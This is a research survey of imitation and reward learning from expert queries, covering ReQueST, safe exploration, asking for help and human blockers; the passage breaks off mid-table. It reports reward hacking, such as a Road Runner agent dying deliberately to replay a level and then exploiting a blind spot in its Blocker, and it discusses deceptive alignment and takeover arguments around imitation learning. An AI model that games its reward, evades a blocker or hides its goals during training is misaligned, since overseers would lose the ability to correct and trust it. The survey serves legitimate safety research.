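Some experts can choose between two actions even when they can't name the right one. In Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, the learner proposes two actions, and the expert tends to prefer the one that would lead to the higher return if she took over afterwards. The learner keeps every model that fits her past answers and lists the best action under each. If the models all agree on the best action, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise it asks her to compare two actions from the list and carries out one of them at random.

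Ignoring logarithms and factors for the number of actions, this takes at most about H × E²/g² comparisons. The gap, g, is the smallest advantage of the best action over any other. It must be positive in every state, including those only a poor learner would reach, so this guarantee loses RAVIOLI's main advantage. If two actions tie for best in even one state, g is zero. The paper relaxes this assumption for one-step decisions but not in its imitation bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) also assumes a positive gap and a linear reward for comparisons between language-model answers.

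In return, a learner that uses comparisons can do better than the expert. If the driver always goes through the town centre out of habit but knows that the bypass is quicker, the car will learn the slow route if it copies her actions, but it can learn the fast one from her comparisons. This works only if she judges the consequences correctly.

When an expert compares two options and one is far better, she picks it almost every time, so her answers reveal little about how much better it is. Under the standard logistic model, the usual eluder dimension grows with a constant that exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) define a version that avoids this growth and conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. But their algorithm asks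 for a comparison in every round, so the result limits the reward lost while learning, not the number of questions.

### What fails for large neural networks

The eluder dimension is the weakest part of this theory. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists bounds for lookup tables, linear and generalised linear models, and kernel methods, but notes that guarantees based on this measure can be too loose. A large network can fit an exception almost anywhere, like the class with one special junction, so its worst-case eluder dimension can be very large even if training seldom produces such exceptions.

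Δ is also hard to compute, because it requires a search over every network that fits the earlier answers. No practical method does this exactly, and an ensemble examines only a handful of those networks. The regression oracle also needs a guarantee that holds on arbitrary sequences of states, which ordinary gradient training doesn't provide. Finally, the margin assumes a short list of actions. With a continuous steering angle, the second-best choice after 3.20 degrees may be 3.21, so the margin is close to zero even when the driver has no doubts.

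The method can still work outside its assumptions. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, RAVIOLI with neural networks asked the expert far fewer questions than learners that asked at every step, and performed as well. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu (2023) proved near-optimal label counts for neural networks in ordinary classification, and exponential savings when the network may abstain. In classification, though, unlike in imitation learning, the learner's mistakes don't change which inputs come next.

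Apart from the extension of RAIL to imperfect classes, all these bounds for imitation also assume that the class contains the expert's policy or a model of her answers. Viano and colleagues assume less. With their algorithm, OVI, the expert supplies actions on the learner's own drives, and the learner only has to be able to represent her *value function*, the return to expect if she takes over after each action. In their experiments, OVI outperformed DAgger most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The guarantee allows a number of questions proportional to H⁵R⁴/ε⁴, times logarithmic factors. For 100 steps, a return range of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ is 10¹⁴ before the logarithmic factors.

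## Is copying actions enough, or must the learner find out the reward?

Most of the methods so far copy the expert's actions without finding out her reasons. On familiar roads, the car doesn't need them, because the bounds on imitation hold for every reward function within the return range. For example, it doesn't matter whether the expert slows down near cyclists out of kindness or fear of a fine.

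But even a perfect copy drives no better than the driver and repeats the driver's faults. The guarantee also holds only for drives that start like the recorded ones and follow the same dynamics, so it doesn't extend to a new city or a car with worn tyres.

A car that had learned what she wanted could plan for the new city and might find a better route than hers. Reddy and colleagues modeled the user's reward for this reason, calling it "a compact, transferable representation of the user's objectives". In their experiments, the agent did better than the demonstrations it started from. In a navigation task, it went straight to the goal, although the demonstrator had wandered, and in a racing game it covered more road than a slow, cautious demonstrator.

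### Why watching doesn't settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to work out the reward from demonstrations alone. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. The set is large, and as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, but the expert's real reward may be a different one from the one this rule of thumb picks.

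Suppose the driver can take the ring road or a street past a school. Perhaps she only minds the time, at one point per minute. Perhaps she also minds passing the school, at 20 points. During roadworks the school street is slower, so both rewards favour the ring road. Once the roadworks end, they disagree:

| Route | Return if only time counts | Return if the school counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road, 20 minutes | −20 | −20 |
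| School street during roadworks, 25 minutes | −25 | −45 |
| School street after roadworks, 15 minutes | −15 | −35 |

Under the choice model from the first section, with β = 1, a driver who cares only about time takes the ring road during the roadworks 99.3% of the time, and one who also wants to avoid the school takes it practically always. Each commute shifts the odds between these two rewards by less than 1%, so after 250 commutes on the ring road the odds would favour the reward that includes the school by only about five to one. If the car instead asks which route she would take if the school street were clear, and she says "the ring road", that single answer favours the same reward by about 150 to one.

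Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the data exactly as it was, however much data there is. One is *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function that gives each state a number (zero for states where the task ends). Ignoring the discount, this is like paying the car 10 points for entering a village and taking them back when it leaves. Every route through the village scores the same as before, so the best policy stays the same in any environment.

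Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action, which can make the learned reward seriously misleading when the dynamics change. Suppose that late braking on a dry road leaves the car just short of the stop line half the time and just past it the other half. The driver's reward is 0 for stopping short and −10 for stopping past the line, an average of −5. A learned reward with these two numbers swapped also averages −5, so it predicts the same behaviour. On a wet road, the car stops past the line 90% of the time. Late braking then averages −9 under the driver's reward but −1 under the learned one. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the dynamics have changed, moving reward this way can give the learned reward any average value. The result requires a reward that can depend on the state that follows an action.

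If the environment stays the same, ambiguity about the reward is harmless for most kinds of data, because every reward that fits the data leads to policies that are optimal under the true reward. But copying a good expert would also work well in that case. The ambiguity matters most when conditions change, and handling such changes is one of the main reasons to learn a reward.

Demonstrations from several environments narrow down the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the expert chooses randomly in a particular way, with better actions more likely. It proves that the expert's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that observing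 expert policies can never remove that constant. The constant makes no difference on a task that never ends, but on a drive that ends on arrival, an extra point per step would encourage the learner to delay arriving.

The learner can also choose the environments. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner free to set the dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of such experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. If it must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

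All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour relates to her reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that people rarely fit the standard assumptions about this. If a driver goes through the town centre out of habit, a learner that assumes she is optimal may infer that she enjoys going that way. To do better than the expert, the learner has to distinguish her mistakes from her preferences, and her demonstrations may not contain enough information to do so.

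### How ReQueST makes up its questions

The question about the school street was useful because the situation had not yet occurred. Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to produce such questions automatically:

1. The agent takes random actions in the training environment, without the user, and fits a *generative model* to what happens. The model estimates how likely each starting state is, and how likely each next state is after a given state and action. Multiplying these probabilities shows how plausible a whole trajectory is.
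2. The agent uses the model to synthesise trajectories that would be informative to ask about.
3. The user labels every step of these trajectories good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The agent retrains its reward model on all the labels, then returns to step 2. The user stops the process when she is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. The agent goes into service. At each step it uses the same generative model to plan the actions with the highest predicted reward.

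The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks that classify steps. The agent averages their probabilities and calculates

predicted reward = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe.

The designer sets the three constants, which are the rewards for good, neutral and unsafe steps. Reddy and colleagues used 1, 0 and −10 in the navigation task and 10, 0 and −1 in the racing game. A step with a 70% chance of being good, a 20% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores −0.3 in the first and 6.9 in the second. The user's labels don't determine how much worse unsafe is than neutral, so part of the reward still depends on the designer's guess.

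Ideally, the agent would ask the question whose answer most improves its performance in the environment where it will work. It can't calculate this because it doesn't know that environment, so ReQueST uses four substitute criteria and synthesises a separate trajectory for each.

The first looks for trajectories on which the four networks disagree most. The second looks for the highest predicted reward. If the user labels such a trajectory neutral or unsafe, she has caught an error that the agent would have exploited. Exploiting such errors is called *reward hacking*. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that ordinary behaviour seldom produces. The fourth looks for trajectories far from all the labelled ones, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is still unreliable.

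A search that only maximised one of these scores might show the driver a car halfway through a lorry, and her answer would be worthless. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory that maximises

score + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the generative model).

When λ is zero, the questions can be as strange as needed to optimize the score. A large λ keeps them realistic, but they may then all show a car in an empty lane.

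### What the simulated users showed

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, all with simulated users.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than a baseline whose queries used images from the training environment. However, Reddy and colleagues had trained the generative model on all ten digits, so ReQueST's queries could include test digits, such as 3, that were never available to the baseline.

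In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training it starts in the lower left corner, on the same side as the goal. In the test it starts in the upper right, beside the trap. Two baselines, one that followed its current reward model and one that moved at random, got user feedback only on places they had reached. Neither learned that the trap existed. Their agents fell into it in 75% of tests and never completed the task. ReQueST could get feedback on any point in the square. It learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agents never entered the trap.

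The second criterion also helped correct an error here. At first the reward model extrapolated along the path from the start to the goal and predicted high rewards beyond the goal, in the far corner. The synthesised trajectories went there and the simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent was deployed.

The 75% comes from a layout that Reddy and colleagues designed to favor unrestricted questions. It shows what can happen when a learner cannot ask about a danger, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

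Car Racing, a video game seen from above, was the hardest of the three tests because each state is an image and the training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST still collected more reward than both baselines, which rarely left the road and so had few unsafe examples to learn from. It did best here in the most realistic setting, where every synthesised trajectory had to follow the learned dynamics. Removing the search for low rewards reduced performance the most, whereas the search for disagreement mattered more in the other two tasks.

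Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST achieves at least twice the final performance of the baselines across the three tasks. Part of that gain comes from having a generative model. When they let a baseline draw random trajectories from the same model, ReQueST remained clearly better in Car Racing, but in the other two tasks its main advantage was faster learning. In the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST's made-up questions helped only when the agent was tested in conditions that differed from training. Under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the original baselines and sometimes did worse.

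### Human raters in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena through a first-person camera and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions to avoid the dangers. Their 160 hours of play trained the generative model. Rating took only another 10 hours. A contractor watched short synthesised clips and drew a curve for each, showing how good every moment was on a scale from −1 to 1. The first 500 curves covered random trajectories, and another 200 covered trajectories that the reward model scored very high or very low.

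The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST training had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. In a second version of the task, the distance between two movable blocks determined the reward signal. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of looking for apples, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

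Human feedback supplied only part of the reward. The contractors rated how close the agent was to an apple, so an agent that maximised their ratings would have stood next to one for ever. Rahtz and colleagues added a programmed bonus of 100 points for making a nearby apple disappear. They also trained an agent on the original method's good, neutral and unsafe labels, but it barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

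Rahtz and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage over imitation because the contractors only had to explore, not do the task well. But it needs more data than imitation, because the generative model has to cover the whole arena and not just the good routes. They didn't train an imitation learner for comparison, so we don't know how well one would have done with 170 hours of apple-eating demonstrations. About 94% of the human time went into learning how the world works, and most of that time would be saved on a task that already has a good simulator.

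### What each kind of answer reveals

The driver can tell the car what to do, how good something is, or which of two things is better.

| Answer | What the car learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An action | What she would do in this state | Why, and how bad the alternatives are |
| A label such as "unsafe" | Which category this step belongs to | What to do instead, and how bad it is |
| A number | How good this step is | What to do instead |
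| A comparison of two drives | Which drive she prefers | Whether either is acceptable |

For a car driving on the roads it trained on, an action is the most direct answer the expert can give, because the car can use it without planning. A label or a number needs a planner to turn it into behaviour, but keeps its meaning when the roads change.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't always show the learner which action is best. Suppose the expert prefers a clear shortcut to the ring road, and the ring road to a jammed shortcut. That ranking fits returns of 10, 8 and 0, but also 10, 3 and 0. If the shortcut jams half the time, it is worth 5 on average, so the car should take the ring road if that is worth 8 and the shortcut if the ring road is worth 3. Skalse and colleagues show that even error-free comparisons of single outcomes are in general insufficient when the environment involves chance.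 Comparisons between gambles do settle such choices, for example asking whether the expert prefers the ring road or a coin toss between a clear shortcut and a jammed one.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who doesn't, because how often she errs indicates how much the options differ. If she prefers one drive to another 99% of the time, the difference in reward is probably large, and if 55% of the time, it is probably small. The learner could work out the reward of every step that can occur if it had unlimited comparisons of short stretches of driving and her errors followed the standard model exactly. In practice, real experts' errors don't fit the model exactly, and the learner can't repeat a question indefinitely.

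Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, object to comparisons because they are relative. A driver comparing two drives will still prefer one of them even if both endanger a cyclist. Poole and Lee instead label the steps of demonstrations "good" or "bad", and use the labels to correct an imitation learner without building a reward model. They add a penalty to the usual imitation loss. The penalty grows with the probability that the policy gives to an action labeled "bad", or to all the other actions if the label is "good".

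The tests used 50 imperfect demonstrations and between 10 and 50 good ones, on simulated tasks with hidden penalties for leaving the intended path or moving too fast. The labels reduced these violations by up to 98%, the best case among several imitation methods. In the tasks with speed limits, a program produced the labels from the violations.

The learner can sometimes keep many possible rewards instead of choosing one. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used comparisons between demonstrations of Atari games to generate 100,000 candidate rewards, weighted by how well they fit the comparisons. This took about five minutes on a laptop, while the older method needed more than ten hours of training for a single candidate. Each candidate is a weighted sum of the same features, so the agent can measure a policy's average features once and then score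 the policy under every candidate by multiplication. The return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the candidates is a cautious estimate of how good it is. This estimate can show whether the remaining ambiguity about the reward matters for a particular policy, provided the true reward resembles some of the candidates.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Recent work combines demonstrations and comparisons, using each where it is strong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot arm that should carry a mug of coffee upright and close to the table while staying away from a laptop and a person. A demonstrator may watch the laptop carefully and forget about the person. A standard learner then starts with a wrong belief about how much avoiding the person matters, and uses its first questions to correct it.

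The robot first uses the demonstrations to diagnose which features the human neglected. It keeps what it learned about the other features, erases its belief about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have almost no weight. Then it picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison it expects to learn the most from. Since it is now uncertain mainly about how much distance from the person matters, the two trajectories differ mainly in that distance. The robot can also tell the human which feature it is unsure about.

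In simulation, this starting belief improved the result over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with twelve people, the corrected starting belief and the explanation each helped, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. However, Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them itself. Explanations can also hurt learning, because if the person attends only to one feature, her answers don't show how to weigh it against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell.

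*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a method that, like ReQueST, uses a learned model of the system to synthesise its questions. In simulations, the method needed more questions when answers were noisy, but its advantage over a learner that didn't choose its questions also grew. Choosing questions well couldn't make up for a reward model too simple to express the true reward. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing comparisons as designing an experiment, in which each question should add as much information as possible about the reward model's parameters. It cautions that researchers have not fully studied how accurate the calculation's approximations are for deep networks.

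*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) leaves out the reward model and studies which states' rewards would most improve the policy if the learner could see only a few. This avoids questions about parts of the reward that affect no decision, but leaves the learner with nothing to carry over to a new task.

### Imitating people as a route to safe AI

The choice between copying and optimising also divides researchers who worry about very capable AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend copying on the grounds that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that gained such control and accepted human extinction would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and training discourages imitations that are easy to tell from the original. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants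 in his Arbital essay *Against mimicry* that imitation rules out such schemes in a way that is "exceptionally simple, robust, and easy to understand".

A learned reward offers no such protection. Cohen and Hutter point out that a reinforcement learner might have an accurate model of what people want and still do something else, since its actions "are selected to maximize reward". Optimisation also selects for actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 100 manoeuvres are equally good, and the model's estimates are off by about one point either way. The highest-scoring manoeuvre will be overrated by about 2.5 points, or by nearly 4 if there are 10,000 to choose from. A copier seldom tries the strange manoeuvres on which a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

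Supporters of learned rewards answer that imitation is limited by the demonstrator, while learning a reward "should enable superhuman performance", as Rahtz and colleagues put it. People can also inspect a reward model before any agent acts on it, as ReQueST's users do. Rahtz and colleagues concede that this works only while people can recognise unsafe behaviour, and that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

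*Against mimicry* raises a different problem with copying, which is that a machine usually can't match a human exactly. Suppose the driver parks neatly nine times out of ten and otherwise gives up and drives on. A car that can't park can still give up exactly as the driver does. Someone has to choose the best imperfect copy, which requires some idea of what the driver was trying to do.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, fears that an AI that imitates people could be dangerous. People plan, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan in a similar but not identical way. For example, it might plan without people's limits on time or ambition. Krueger writes that "imitation learning might produce an AI which implements an unaligned planning process", but is unsure how much this matters and adds that small errors in the copy may be harmless.

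Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. A model that acted like a human in most situations and like a perfect optimiser in a few would also be an oddly complicated explanation of the data. This argument is persuasive for situations like those in the data. A commenter in the forum discussion *imitation learning is probably existentially safe* objects that there is "zero data on what a human would do" with sudden power over everyone else, and that some people might well abuse it. The commenter still thinks imitation is probably safe, because it is unlikely to give an AI such power.

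Cohen and Hutter also answer the argument from *deceptive alignment*, in which a part of the system with its own goals imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues those goals later. They doubt this for two reasons. First, predicting human actions does not require that part to believe it has a future in the outside world. Second, the network must contain something else that works out what a human would do, so the scheming part would only be approving its output, and training should replace the scheming part with something more useful. They say the second reason falls short of a knockdown argument. Both sides rely on reasoning about what training would favour, without experiments.

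Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion covers only pure imitation. If no human had ever played Go, a learner could not have learned the game by copying, but it could have learned by playing against itself. Developers who want more than human ability therefore have a reason to let an imitator go on learning from rewards. Once it does, it stops choosing actions by their resemblance to a human's, so the argument for its safety no longer applies.

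## How can the learner find out what is unsafe without doing it?

The more carefully an expert drives, the less her demonstrations show about where danger begins. If she always leaves at least a metre and a half between herself and a cyclist, her recordings contain hundreds of safe passes and no close ones, so a car that learns from them can't tell whether the danger begins at 1.4 metres or at 40 centimetres.

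The car could find out what is unsafe by driving closer, but it can't undo a collision. Most learning theory ignores this problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that all earlier formal work on imitation assumes an environment that restarts, so a crash would do no lasting damage. With ReQueST, the learner avoided real danger by asking about imagined unsafe states, but this requires a generative model that can produce them. Without one, the learner needs help from someone who already knows what to avoid.

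### How small risks multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this into a precise problem. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either picks an action or queries a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff μ of a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

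μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as T grows, and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as well.

If each of the 6,000 decisions in a commute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, the car arrives safely only 55% of the time. If that chance is 1 in a million, the car arrives safely 99.4% of the time, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 250 commutes without a crash.

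No-regret guarantees like DAgger's are too weak to keep the agent safe, because they only limit the average loss per round. For example, the average risk per round might fall in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, from 1% over 10,000 rounds to 0.1% over a million. The total risk, summed over all rounds, would still rise from 100 to 1,000, and the agent would have practically no chance of surviving either run. For the total to shrink as T grows, the average risk has to fall faster than 1/T.

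The agent never observes μ, because in real life one sees whether a crash happened, not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues instead assume what they call *local generalization*: the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. If the agent uses her action for input x′ when it faces input x, the payoff changes by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If the driver brakes when the gap ahead is 30 metres, braking should be nearly as safe as her own choice at 31.

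### When occasional questions are not enough

Local generalization doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed. Plaut and colleagues proved that even with it, if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. This means there are problems on which the mentor always survives and the agent almost certainly doesn't.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If L is 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong actions the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having survived.

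This works only with the right number of sections, so the proof uses far more sections than queries but far fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time.

Few real experts behave like this mentor, whose safe action switches more and more often along the line as the task gets longer. The positive result excludes such mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. It is enough for the class to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. If the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few points, a finite *VC dimension* is also enough. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce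 every combination of two actions.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate go to zero. It runs a standard online learner that keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. This limits how often the agent is wrong. The agent also asks for help with unfamiliar inputs, which limits how dangerous each wrong action can be.

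The algorithm never uses payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the driver never has to explain what she counts as a catastrophe. She has to avoid catastrophes herself, because the guarantee only compares the car with her. Local generalization also has to hold. If every departure from her action were fatal, the car could not make a single mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that this cannot be guaranteed even when the class has a finite VC dimension.

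### Asking in unfamiliar states

In the 2024 model, the agent earns no reward for making progress, and its performance is compared with the mentor's on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. The agent's actions determine which states it reaches next, and it cannot return from some of them. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved after its mistake, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

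At each step, the agent does the following:

1. An ordinary online learner, which takes no account of irreversible mistakes, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the earlier states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose the proposed action, it finds the nearest.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and does what she says. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

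The agent also occasionally asks the expert at random, to train the online learner. The second step takes into account the action the learner is about to take, which CRSAIL's distance rule does not. For example, a car about to accelerate compares its situation only with those in which the driver accelerated, so even a hundred examples of her braking in similar situations wouldn't make accelerating count as familiar.

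An agent that avoids catastrophe in this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof relies on the guarantee holding for all suitable payoff functions at once. Plaut and colleagues choose functions that track the probability of moving into particular sets of states, so the agent must reach much the same states as the mentor, with similar probabilities.

If n numbers describe a state, the agent asks at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions in T steps. Leaving out constants, that is the following share of all steps:

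| Numbers describing a state | One million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 23 (as in the Pusher task) | 75% | 65% |

One of the constants left out of the bound can grow exponentially with n, because the agent has to cover the whole space with answers. For a robot arm, the bound therefore does not guarantee any saving in queries over a run of realistic length. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from a set of demonstrations could help a great deal.

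The agent also needs a reliable measure of familiarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent has to treat them as very different. This requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built, though the agent doesn't need to know why the spots differ. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

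### Acting only where plausible experts agree

Cohen and colleagues use a list of models of the demonstrator instead of distances. Their imitator gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models by weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

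Suppose three models of the driver are plausible as the car approaches a zebra crossing. In these models, she brakes with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and otherwise coasts. The car brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.1 and asks her with the remaining 0.3. If she always braked there in a fourth plausible model, the car would never coast unless she told it to.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation, the agent chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client left. Most steps needed no recommendation,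 so those questions covered roughly 4% of its decisions.

The theory covers environments that never restart, and demonstrators who act randomly and change their behaviour over time. Let w be the true model's prior weight and A the number of actions. If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over an endless run, the expected total is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

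The total is finite, so questions must eventually become rare. For the travel agent, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start with equal weight, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps.

The true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%. A smaller α is safer, but it leaves more models plausible, so the imitator asks the expert more often. Setting α well requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for that.

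They also proved that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. However, the upper bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls slowly as its probability under the demonstrator falls. Even for extremely rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability, say from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, lowers the bound by a factor of only about eight. The result also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which may not hold if pedestrians behave differently when they see that nobody is driving.

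All these guarantees require the demonstrator to match one of the models exactly. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because the calculations become intractable in complex environments. Their own algorithm must also be given the mentor's policy class, and it keeps a weight for every policy in a large approximation of that class.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

A human can also protect a learner that doesn't imitate her. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained reinforcement learners on three Atari games while a human overseer checked every action before the agent carried it out. If an action would have caused a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, which had learned from the overseer's decisions which actions to stop,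 took over for the rest of training.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. Neither happened with the overseer and then the Blocker in place, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. That is the same 1 in 10,000 risk as in the commuting example, and it still gives the agent a 45% chance of dying within 6,000 frames.

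Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker prevented this until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then found it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20. SafeDAgger's classifier can make similar mistakes, but an imitator has no reward that would lead it to exploit them.

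Agents that lost points for catastrophes but weren't blocked never stopped causing them, even in Pong, because they kept forgetting what they had learned. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

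(time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes the Blocker needs to see).

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw about one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. Because careful agents produce few examples of danger, they suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or calling the human only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

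The method assumes that the human recognises every catastrophe in time to prevent it. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that a last-moment action could avert, and they slowed the games down so that the overseer could keep up. On a road, an overseer could block a car from pulling out in front of a lorry, but once the car is sliding on ice, there may be no safe action left.

### Checking a finished policy against many rewards

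Some methods don't need a person available while the agent learns. One way is to train a policy first and then estimate how badly it might perform. Brown and Niekum's cautious estimate, for example, is the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the candidate rewards. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this estimate exposes bad policies. The paper computes a lower limit on the return, whereas an older method put an upper limit on the *policy loss*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one under the expert's reward.

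They used 12 demonstrations of each game, which give 66 pairs to compare. They then scored several policies, including one that did nothing at all:

| Game and policy | Average estimate | Cautious estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
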